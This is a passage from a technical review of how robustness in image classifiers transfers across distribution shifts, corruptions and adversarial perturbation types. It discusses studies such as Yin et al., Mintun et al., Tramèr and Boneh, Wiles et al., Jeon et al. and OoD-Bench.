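A similar experiment on smaller pictures had nearly the opposite result. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 pictures. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on all the others and tested it on the one left out. These networks averaged 92% accuracy on the left-out corruption, compared with 76% for an ordinary network. On impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper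 noise, accuracy rose from 54% to 90%.

The number of related corruptions may explain part of the difference, since CIFAR-10-C has several noises and several blurs. The noise tests also differed, because Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise only after removing colour and reducing contrast to 30%. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain, but together they show that "noise" is too broad a category to predict transfer.

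### Fine detail and broad pattern

Yin and colleagues looked for a property of the corruptions that would predict transfer better, and proposed spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns with different widths, directions and strengths. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and make up the broad layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while narrow stripes have a high spatial frequency and make up fine detail, such as fur, sharp edges and grain. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each striped pattern is.

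Yin and colleagues found which frequencies a corruption changes by subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one and applying the Fourier transform to the difference. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, which make up the broad pattern of the image. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has far more fine detail, which is at high frequencies, than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad pattern.

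This suggests why training on noise could help with some corruptions and hurt with others. A network that learns to ignore fine detail should do better on noisy and blurred images, but worse when fog changes the broad patterns it relies on. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five levels of severity. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel, and the low-pass filter removes fine detail from every image before it enters the network.

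| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 69% | 60% | 86% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 71% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
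| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on the three other noises in CIFAR-10-C by 21 to 29 points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on reduced contrast. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than 3 points, so a general decline doesn't explain the losses on fog and contrast. Training a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures had the same effect, raising its accuracy from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise and lowering it from 57% to 47% on fog. Accuracy on pixelation and accuracy on contrast showed no clear correlation across random seeds, but noise training moves them in opposite directions.

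The filter is the most direct evidence for the frequency explanation, because it removes fine detail without adding noise. It too helped on noise, pixelation and blur and hurt on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the broad pattern instead of fine detail raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%.

Yin and colleagues also added stripe patterns to the pictures, one at a time and at a fixed strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones.

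Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. The researchers trained a network on random noise designed to have the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If only frequency mattered, this network should have done well on fog. It was less accurate than an ordinary network at every severity, and in the heaviest fog its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. The training did make the network more robust to low-frequency stripes.

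Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but can't ignore the broad pattern in the same way because photographs consist mostly of it. Fog also reduces contrast, an effect that added noise does not reproduce. So two corruptions can change the same frequencies but require different invariances.

AutoAugment, in the last column, is a varied mixture of image edits that its makers chose to improve ordinary accuracy. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits, it improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions except pixelation. So a method can improve accuracy on noise without reducing it on fog.

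Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) found that features robust to corruption become scarcer in deeper layers under both Gaussian noise and fog. The features that withstand noise may not be the same ones that withstand fog.

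### When the accuracy line breaks down

Frequency also helps explain why ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under some corruptions much better than under others. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10 networks with three architectures. They trained the networks on ordinary pictures, with AugMix (the mixture of simple edits described earlier), or with Gaussian noise. They also pruned each network by different methods, removing 50% to 95% of its weights, which produced many related models with different accuracies.

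For each combination of architecture and training method, they fitted a line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy on the probit scale. The table gives the R² of these fits, averaged over the three architectures.

| Test | What it mainly changes | Ordinary training | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Broad pattern | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Reduced contrast | Broad pattern | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
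| Defocus blur | Middle frequencies | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | Fine detail | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Impulse noise | Fine detail | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

With ordinary training, in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy well under the two shifts that change an image's broad pattern, but poorly under blur and noise. For Gaussian noise, the average slope was negative, though the fit was weak. After training with Gaussian noise, the relationship became positive and very tight for noisy images but looser for contrast. AugMix had a similar effect on blur.

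Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy better when the frequencies in the training images match those in the test images. The raw correlation between accuracies on two shifts therefore also depends on training. In-distribution accuracy can make accuracy on noise correlate with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 among networks trained on noise, but hardly at all among networks trained on ordinary images.

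They also looked for a property of a network that would predict its robustness to many shifts. The most promising one relies on the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and position of each stripe pattern in an image. Objects usually stay recognizable when the strengths change but the positions do not. The researchers gradually replaced the strengths in one picture with those from another and recorded how much they could replace before the network's prediction changed.

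They measured this distance in 33 variants of CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned web images. It accounted for 75% to 95% of the variation in accuracy on each of eight shifts, five natural and three synthetic. In 33 other networks, the figure ranged from 15% on ImageNet-A to 93% on Gaussian noise. This looks like a general kind of robustness, at least within the CLIP family. However, the 33 variants came from only three networks, and the distance was not adjusted for ordinary accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that no single measure was consistently the best predictor.

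### Measuring resemblance before the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the resemblance between artificial shifts and used it to predict transfer, which the disagreement over natural photographs had left as an open possibility. They noticed that people usually exclude the test corruptions from the training data but may include edits that have nearly the same effect. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur. Networks trained with such overlays did much better on motion blur, while networks trained with colour changes did not.

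Their measure uses a network trained without any of the edits being compared. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for a picture x. The effect of an edit t is then

f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Two edits resemble each other if they move these numbers in a similar direction by a similar amount. To compare an augmentation method with a corruption, the researchers drew 100,000 random edits from the method and took the distance from the corruption to the closest one:

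distance = minimum over sampled edits a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where f(c) is the average effect of the corruption.

They used the closest edit instead of the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance between the edits and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, so combinations that matched a corruption more closely tended to produce fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions. The correlation is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, because the distance does not depend on the trained networks' test results.

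If augmentation helps mainly by resembling the test corruptions, much of the progress on ImageNet-C should disappear on corruptions unlike those in it. To check this, the researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance, creating ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network did about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

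| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT (noise chosen to be difficult) | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

The seven special methods lowered the error rate by an average of 9.2 points on ImageNet-C but by only 4.3 on the new set. The ranking was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two columns. But this covers only eight networks, and much of the correlation comes from the ordinary network and the combined method at the two ends. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, yet AugMix is 4 points better on the new set.

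Averages over ten corruptions also hide large differences. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error rate by 31 points on noise of a single frequency, but by only 2.4 points on "inverse sparkles". Without two of the corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost no better than ordinary training. One of those two is a noise that seems similar to impulse noise even though the distance measure placed it far away, so the measure can miss similarities. Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, and these did not consistently do worse on the new set.

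### From one attack to another

Adversarial attacks allow an even more precise comparison, because each type has an exact limit on how much it may change a picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

- L∞ attacks limit the largest change to any one pixel value, so they can change every pixel slightly.
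- L1 attacks limit the sum of all the changes, so they can change a few pixels a lot.
- L2 attacks limit the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is between the other two.
- JPEG attacks limit the changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent the picture.
- Elastic attacks move pixels smoothly, as if stretching a rubber sheet.

In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50 networks against each of five attack types at several strengths, then tested them against all five, using 32 attacks in total. Training against stronger elastic attacks generally made networks more robust to those attacks but less accurate against every other type. Training against L2 attacks transferred better. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

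Attack strength can easily distort such comparisons. A network may seem robust to an unfamiliar attack only because the attack is too weak to fool most networks. Kang and colleagues showed that testing some attack types over a narrower range of strengths made L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results. They therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the strength of one attack type compares with that of another.

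### A case in which no classifier can resist both

The failures so far could be due to poor training methods, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that in some simple problems, no training method can produce a classifier that resists two types of attack.

Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Each weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but together they can carry a lot.

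For example, take d = 10,000 and α = 3, so η = 0.03. If the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has mean 300 and standard deviation 100, and a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attack that lowers every weak feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −300 and makes this classifier almost always wrong. The same attack hardly affects x₀, so a classifier that uses only x₀ withstands it. An L1 attack with a total budget of 2 can defeat the x₀ classifier by turning x₀ from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2, which is too little to affect the first classifier much.

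Combining the two features can't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier receives an input with x₀ = +1 and weak features that look like those of label −1. The true label could be +1 if an L∞ attack shifted the weak features, or −1 if an L1 attack flipped x₀. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier must be wrong at least half the time, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts of the image.

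As Tramèr and Boneh note, real images have many more features than their construction, so the theorem does not show that such conflicts are unavoidable in practice. The conflict was smaller in their CIFAR-10 experiments. When each network was tested against the one type of attack it was trained on, accuracy was 71.0% for L∞ attacks and 66.2% for L1 attacks. Without a conflict, a single network could reach up to 66.2% against whichever attack was worse for each image, but the best network trained on both reached 61.1%.

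Robustness transferred unequally between L1 and L∞ attacks. The network trained against L1 attacks got 53% against L∞ attacks, while the one trained against L∞ attacks got only about 19% against L1 attacks. Almost no robustness transferred between L∞ attacks and rotations in either direction. A network trained on both L∞ attacks and rotations was less robust to a mixture of them than to either one alone. It got 65.7% against the worse of the two, but 56.0% when an attacker combined weaker versions of both.

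Robustness sometimes only appeared to transfer from one attack to another. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a network trained against L∞ attacks also seemed to resist many L1 and L2 attacks. These attacks follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to the picture affect the network's error. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the attacks had no gradient to follow. Attacks that do not use gradients easily caused it to misclassify images.

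### What 706 models show about unseen attacks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's robustness (its accuracy under attack) on ordinary test pictures predicts its robustness when the pictures change and when the attack changes. They compared 706 models, most of them trained to resist either L∞ or L2 attacks.

When the images changed but the attack did not, in-distribution robustness predicted robustness under the shift very well. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, R² was 0.93 to 0.99 on four natural shifts and 0.81 to 0.99 on 15 corruptions. If the fits cover the same models, robustness on CIFAR-10.1 and robustness in fog must correlate at about 0.96 or more, by the formula for two shifts that both follow in-distribution performance. As with ordinary accuracy, this does not show that models with equal in-distribution robustness would rank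 in the same order on both shifts.

Robustness to the attack used in training predicted robustness to some unseen attacks better than others. The table gives the R² between the two for each unseen attack, measured on ordinary test pictures. PPGD and LPA limit how different the altered picture looks according to a neural network, StAdv moves pixels, and ReColor changes colours. In the L∞ and L2 rows, the unseen attack is either a stronger version of the training attack or the other of these two types.

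| Unseen attack | CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | ImageNet, trained on L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| L2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average robustness to all six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Robustness to the training attack is a good predictor of robustness to a stronger version of it, and a fairly good one when the attack switches between L∞ and L2. But for CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ attacks, it is a poor predictor of robustness to StAdv and LPA, which the high R² for the average obscures. The StAdv result fits the earlier experiments, in which robustness to moving pixels and robustness to changing their values had little in common.

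A low R² means that, among these models, more robustness to the training attack did not go with more robustness to the unseen one. Adversarial training may still give some protection against the unseen attack. R² can also be low because nearly all models have similar accuracy against an attack. The table compares each unseen attack only with the training attack, so it doesn't show whether models that resist LPA also resist StAdv.

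Even the strong relationships are less useful for choosing among the best models. Li and colleagues found that the weakest fits, such as those for noise, fog and contrast, weakened further when they left out poorly performing models. One CIFAR-10 model ranked 22nd for robustness on ordinary pictures but 57th overall under shift, largely because Gaussian noise lowered its robustness by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

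Another model ranked 70th, with 54% robustness to the training attack compared with the leading model's 71%. But it averaged 46% robustness against the six unseen attacks, while the leading model averaged 36%.

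## Controlled shifts and large comparisons of training methods

Researchers can also create a shift without altering images, by choosing which ones go into the training set. Two large studies did this in nearly the same way but summarized their results in opposite terms. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, concluded that "the best methods are not consistent over different datasets and shifts". Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, concluded that a model that generalizes better under one shift "tends to be effective for others".

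Conflicting advice about robustness often comes from groups that measure different things. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) point out that separate research programmes used attacks, corruptions or other stand-ins for robustness, reached different recommendations, and never tested those recommendations under the same conditions. The two studies here share most of their framework, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

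### Three shifts made from coloured shapes

Both studies describe an image by its attributes. In dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, these include shape, colour and size. One attribute, such as shape, is the label that the network has to predict. The probability of an image x together with its attributes is

p(attributes, x) = p(attributes) × p(x | attributes).

The first factor, how often each combination of attributes occurs, differs between training and testing, while the second, what a given combination (such as a small red square) looks like, stays fixed.

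The table gives invented counts for training sets of 900 images. Each cell lists the numbers of red, yellow and blue images. The test set always contains equal numbers of images for all nine combinations of shape and colour.

| Training set | Squares | Ellipses | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Spurious correlation | 300, 0, 0 | 0, 300, 0 | 0, 0, 300 |
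| Low-data drift | 10, 145, 145 | 10, 145, 145 | 10, 145, 145 |
| Unseen data shift | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 150, 0 |

Under spurious correlation, a network that classifies by colour alone gets every training image right but only a third of the test images. Jeon and colleagues made this shift slightly easier by letting 1% of the training images break the link between colour and label.

Under low-data drift, colour carries no information about shape, so there is no shortcut to learn. The task is still hard because the network sees only 30 red images in training, while a third of the test images are red. Unseen data shift is the extreme case, in which one colour is missing from training. Wiles and colleagues require at least two colours to remain, so that the network has some chance of learning that colour doesn't matter.

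These three shifts are building blocks for others. For a label and one other attribute,

p(label, attribute) = p(label | attribute) × p(attribute).

Spurious correlation changes the first factor, and the other two shifts change the second. So any shift in how these two attributes occur is one of these changes or a combination of them.

In these controlled experiments, the test set stays the same and the training set changes, so each shift requires training a new network. The studies therefore show whether a training method that helps when colour and shape are correlated also helps when a colour is missing, but not whether a single trained network that withstands one shift also withstands another.

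### Nineteen methods and no overall winner

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 networks with 19 methods on six data sets. Four of these (dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNorb) contain simple objects, either computer-drawn or photographed under controlled conditions. The other two are Camelyon17 (the tissue images from several hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras). The methods included changes of architecture and special training procedures, and they ran each one with five random seeds.

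The best method depended on both the shift and the data.

| Shift | Data | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Average over data sets | CycleGAN |
| Low-data drift | Average over data sets | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | Ranks over all data sets | Pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation |
| Unseen data shift | The four sets of simple objects | Pretraining |
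| Unseen data shift | Camelyon17 | Augmentation or DANN |
| Unseen data shift | iWildCam | ViT or MLP |

CycleGAN is a program that learns to change one attribute of an image while leaving the rest alone, for example turning a red square blue. It does well under spurious correlation because it can produce the combinations missing from the training set, but the attribute to change has to be known. DANN trains a network so that a second network can't use the first one's internal features to predict the attribute's value, such as which hospital an image came from. ViT and MLP are architectures. A ViT, or vision transformer, relates patches of an image to one another, and an MLP is a basic neural network with no built-in assumptions about image layout.

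Individual image edits were just as inconsistent. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits to the training images, and Wiles and colleagues tested each edit separately under unseen data shift. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNorb and iWildCam. Changing the colours helped on most data sets but hurt on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues explain that an augmentation helps if it imitates an attribute that varies in the data, and otherwise may waste the network's capacity. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentations work best against corruptions they resemble.

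The choice of label can determine whether a shift is difficult. When Wiles and colleagues tested networks on dSprites, training methods differed in how well they recognized shapes in an unseen colour, but every method was almost perfect at recognizing the colour of an unseen shape.

### Twenty-six methods and consistent gains

Jeon and colleagues adopted the same three shifts and added combinations of them. For instance, a training set might tie shape to object colour while leaving out one background colour. They used five controlled data sets, three of simple objects and two of photographs (CelebA faces and DeepFashion clothing), with 33 training sets for each. Together with iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite image set fMoW, this gave 168 pairs of training and test data. They trained or tested more than 100,000 models using 26 methods.

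Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts, and adding another shift to it hardly lowered accuracy further. Low-data drift and unseen data shift were harder together than separately, but still easier than spurious correlation alone. Jeon and colleagues based this comparison mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets about the same size. On Shapes3D, the training set for spurious correlation has only 65 images, compared with 624 for low-data drift.

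Their evidence for consistency is a colour chart showing how much each method changes accuracy under each shift, compared with an ordinary ResNet-18 and averaged over the five controlled data sets. The augmentation methods improved accuracy under every shift. Some methods designed for one shift also helped under others, although Jeon and colleagues found that most specialized methods gave limited improvements.

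The table shows average accuracy in per cent for ten of the methods. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet. The natural data sets are iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ViT | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
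| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D (learned image alterations) | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| PnD (detects and removes shortcuts) | 68.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| GroupDRO (gives more weight to the worst group) | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM (seeks features that work in every group) | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

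Pretraining raised the accuracy of every method in the table on both kinds of data. Augmentation helped less consistently. Networks trained from scratch with AugMix, RandAugment or AutoAugment beat the ordinary ResNet-18 by 7 to 9 points on the controlled data but fell about 2 points below it on the natural data. On the controlled data, PnD beat the ResNet-18 by almost 6 points when both were trained from scratch, but fell almost 4 points below it when both were pretrained.

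With pretraining, the three augmentation methods appear to gain 6 to 9 points on the natural data, but much of this may come from a larger network. Jeon and colleagues say that all methods are based on ResNet-18. On iWildCam, however, the augmentation methods used exactly as much memory as a ResNet-50, more than three times as much as a ResNet-18. If they ran on a ResNet-50, the right baseline is 67.8% instead of 61.6%, and the gains shrink to between 0.3 and 2.5 points.

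### Where the studies really differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups ask different questions. Jeon and colleagues ask whether a method that helps under one shift usually helps under others, while Wiles and colleagues ask whether the same method performs best under every shift. Several methods can help under almost every shift even if the best one varies from shift to shift. Wiles and colleagues also found that pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation generally improved accuracy under all three shifts.

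The choice of methods also gave the later study fewer chances to find a change in the winner. That study left out methods that need information about the shift, including CycleGAN and DANN, two of the winners in the earlier study. It treated pretraining, a third winner, as a condition that applies to every method instead of as a competing method.

The studies seem to disagree about small training sets. Wiles and colleagues found that ready-made augmentations such as RandAugment performed poorly when they reduced the amount of training data. Jeon and colleagues got their largest gains from the same kind of augmentation with training sets of about 50 to 1,600 images, and saw a similar overall pattern when they varied the size. They chose some augmentation settings separately for different data sets, which may have helped, but neither study isolates the reason.

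A more serious problem for the claim that robustness carries over is that all the augmentation methods in the later study also improved the ResNet-18's accuracy when there was no shift. A method that adds six points both without a shift and under each of the three shifts would look beneficial everywhere in a chart of accuracy gains, even though each shift still lowers accuracy by as much as before. Jeon and colleagues did not subtract the gain without a shift, so their chart can't distinguish greater robustness from better learning in general.

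Jeon and colleagues also used the same test images for every shift, so chance results on those images can carry over between tests and make methods look more consistent than they are. The DeepFashion test set has only 80 images, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points for a network with 80% accuracy. Averaging over the five data sets also hides differences, because a large gain on one can outweigh small losses on the other four.

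### Correlations from the published accuracies

Jeon and colleagues do not report a correlation between shifts, but some can be calculated from the accuracies they list for individual methods. Across the 20 methods in their tables that involved training, the correlation between average accuracy on the controlled data and average accuracy on the natural data is 0.28 from scratch (95% interval −0.18 to 0.65) and 0.49 with pretraining (0.06 to 0.77). Both intervals are wide. So the methods that did best on the controlled shifts were at most moderately likely to be the best on natural ones.

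The three natural data sets can also be compared with one another.

| Data sets | Correlation, from scratch | Correlation, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam and fMoW | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| iWildCam and Camelyon17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| fMoW and Camelyon17 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Accuracy on the wildlife photographs (iWildCam) is strongly correlated with accuracy on the satellite images (fMoW), but neither is a good predictor of accuracy on the tissue images (Camelyon17). For example, L2D with pretraining is the best of the 20 methods on Camelyon17, at 94.9%, but only 14th on iWildCam and 15th on fMoW.

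One possible reason is that iWildCam and fMoW involve similar shifts. According to Jeon and colleagues, both combine unseen places with uneven amounts of data, whereas the images in Camelyon17 differ between hospitals in several uncontrolled ways. The strong correlation may also reflect ordinary accuracy, which these figures don't adjust for. With pretraining, the same five methods have the lowest accuracy on both iWildCam and fMoW. Leaving them out lowers the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.40, which is no longer significant with 15 methods. The correlation therefore depends heavily on a few methods that did badly on both datasets, and it is much less useful for choosing among the good ones. This doesn't prove that the correlation is spurious, because removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation.

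The vision-language models in the study, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, are an extreme case. Without further training, they averaged 82% on the controlled data but only 32% on the natural data. Unfamiliar tasks probably explain most of this difference. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one such model, LLaVA-1.5, from 5% to 91% on iWildCam and from 51% to 95% on Camelyon17.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

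*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides shifts into two kinds and gives a formula for the size of each. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as a drawing style that is new at test time. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but are related to the label differently in each.

Let z stand for features that do not determine the right label, such as colour when the task is to name a shape. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of them, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

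diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ over labels y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either data set.

The coloured shapes illustrate the formulas, with sums in place of the integrals. In the example of unseen data shift, blue never occurs in training but makes up a third of the test set, so diversity shift is ½ × 1/3, or about 0.17. Red and yellow are unrelated to shape in both sets, so correlation shift is zero. In the example of spurious correlation, all three colours are equally common in both sets, so diversity shift is zero. For each colour, one shape has a probability of 1 in training and 1/3 in testing, while the other two each have 0 in training and 1/3 in testing. These differences add up to 4/3 for each colour, so correlation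 shift is ½ × 4/3, or about 0.67.

The example of low-data drift scores zero on both measures because red occurs in both sets, although it is rare in training, and its relation to shape does not change. The two-part scheme is therefore close to that of Wiles and colleagues, but it does not detect low-data drift, one of their three shifts, when it occurs alone.

Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, then apply the formulas to the features it has learned. This method gives a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of zero for PACS, where networks have to recognize objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour as a shortcut, it gives a diversity shift of zero and a correlation shift of 0.55.

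Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Camelyon17's estimated diversity shift is 1.07, which is above the theoretical maximum, with an error of 0.80. ImageNet-R's is only 0.06, although its paintings, toys and other renditions look very different from ImageNet's photographs. The method separates the clearest cases well, but its estimates for less obvious shifts warrant caution.

### Better on one kind of shift, worse on the other

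Ye and colleagues then compared plain training with 15 methods designed for shifted data. Four of their data sets have mainly diversity shift: PACS, Camelyon17, OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects in four styles) and Terra Incognita (wild animals at different camera locations). Three have mainly correlation shift: Colored MNIST, a version of CelebA in which hair colour is linked to gender, and NICO, in which animals and vehicles swap their usual backgrounds at test time.

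On each data set, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above the error range of plain training, −1 if it was below that range and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total scores of seven methods. A "source" is one group of training data, such as the data from one hospital or in one drawing style.

| Method | What it does | Diversity shift, four data sets | Correlation shift, three data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
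| RSC | Mutes the features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Makes features from different sources look alike | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| Plain training | | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | Evens out the error across sources | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the source with the most errors | −1 | +1 |
| IRM | Seeks features that predict the label equally well in every source | −1 | 0 |
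| DANN | Removes signs of the source from the features | −2 | −3 |

The five methods that beat plain training on one kind of shift all did worse than plain training on the other. Across all 16 methods, including plain training, the correlation between the two scores is −0.08. The 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.43, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a moderate one.

The scores make the trade-off look stronger than it is. On Camelyon17, RSC scored a point with an accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 94.7% for plain training. VREx's positive score for correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 29.9% for plain training. On CelebA and NICO, it was within the error range of plain training. MMD has a negative score for correlation shift, but its average accuracy over the three data sets is 68.5%, more than 5 percentage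 points above plain training, because of its high accuracy on Colored MNIST. The results are good evidence that none of these methods reliably helps with both kinds of shift, but weaker evidence that a method that helps with one must hurt with the other.

Ye and colleagues also tested three of the methods on ImageNetV2, for which they had estimated almost no diversity shift and a correlation shift of 0.49. Plain training came first with 32.4% accuracy, followed by CORAL (a method similar to MMD) with 31.9%, SagNet with 31.0% and RSC with 28.3%. This order fits the theory, because RSC and SagNet had done better under diversity shift. But earlier sections showed that accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely follows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which this comparison doesn't report, so RSC may simply have learned ImageNet less well.

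### What happens when every method gets the general improvements

Jeon and colleagues later found methods that help under every shift. Their results probably differ from these because the two studies counted different things as methods. The most widely useful techniques in the later study were augmentation and pretraining. Ye and colleagues gave augmentation to plain training as well as to its competitors, and pretrained the networks for every data set except Colored MNIST and NICO. Because the methods they compared shared these general improvements, their comparison isolated the effect of each specialized method, which depended on the shift.

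This resembles what happens when researchers control for ordinary accuracy in correlations across shifts. Changes that make a network better at the task tend to help under many shifts, but there is no particular reason to expect a method aimed at one cause of failure to help with another. The parallel is rough because neither study measured how much of each gain came from ordinary accuracy.

Differences between studies can also be as large as differences between shifts. On Camelyon17, GroupDRO scored half a point higher than plain training in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but more than 3 points lower than an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18 in Jeon and colleagues' experiments. The two groups tuned and selected their networks differently. Earlier experiments also showed that accuracy on Camelyon17 varies greatly between training runs, so a single score from one study is weak evidence about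 a method.

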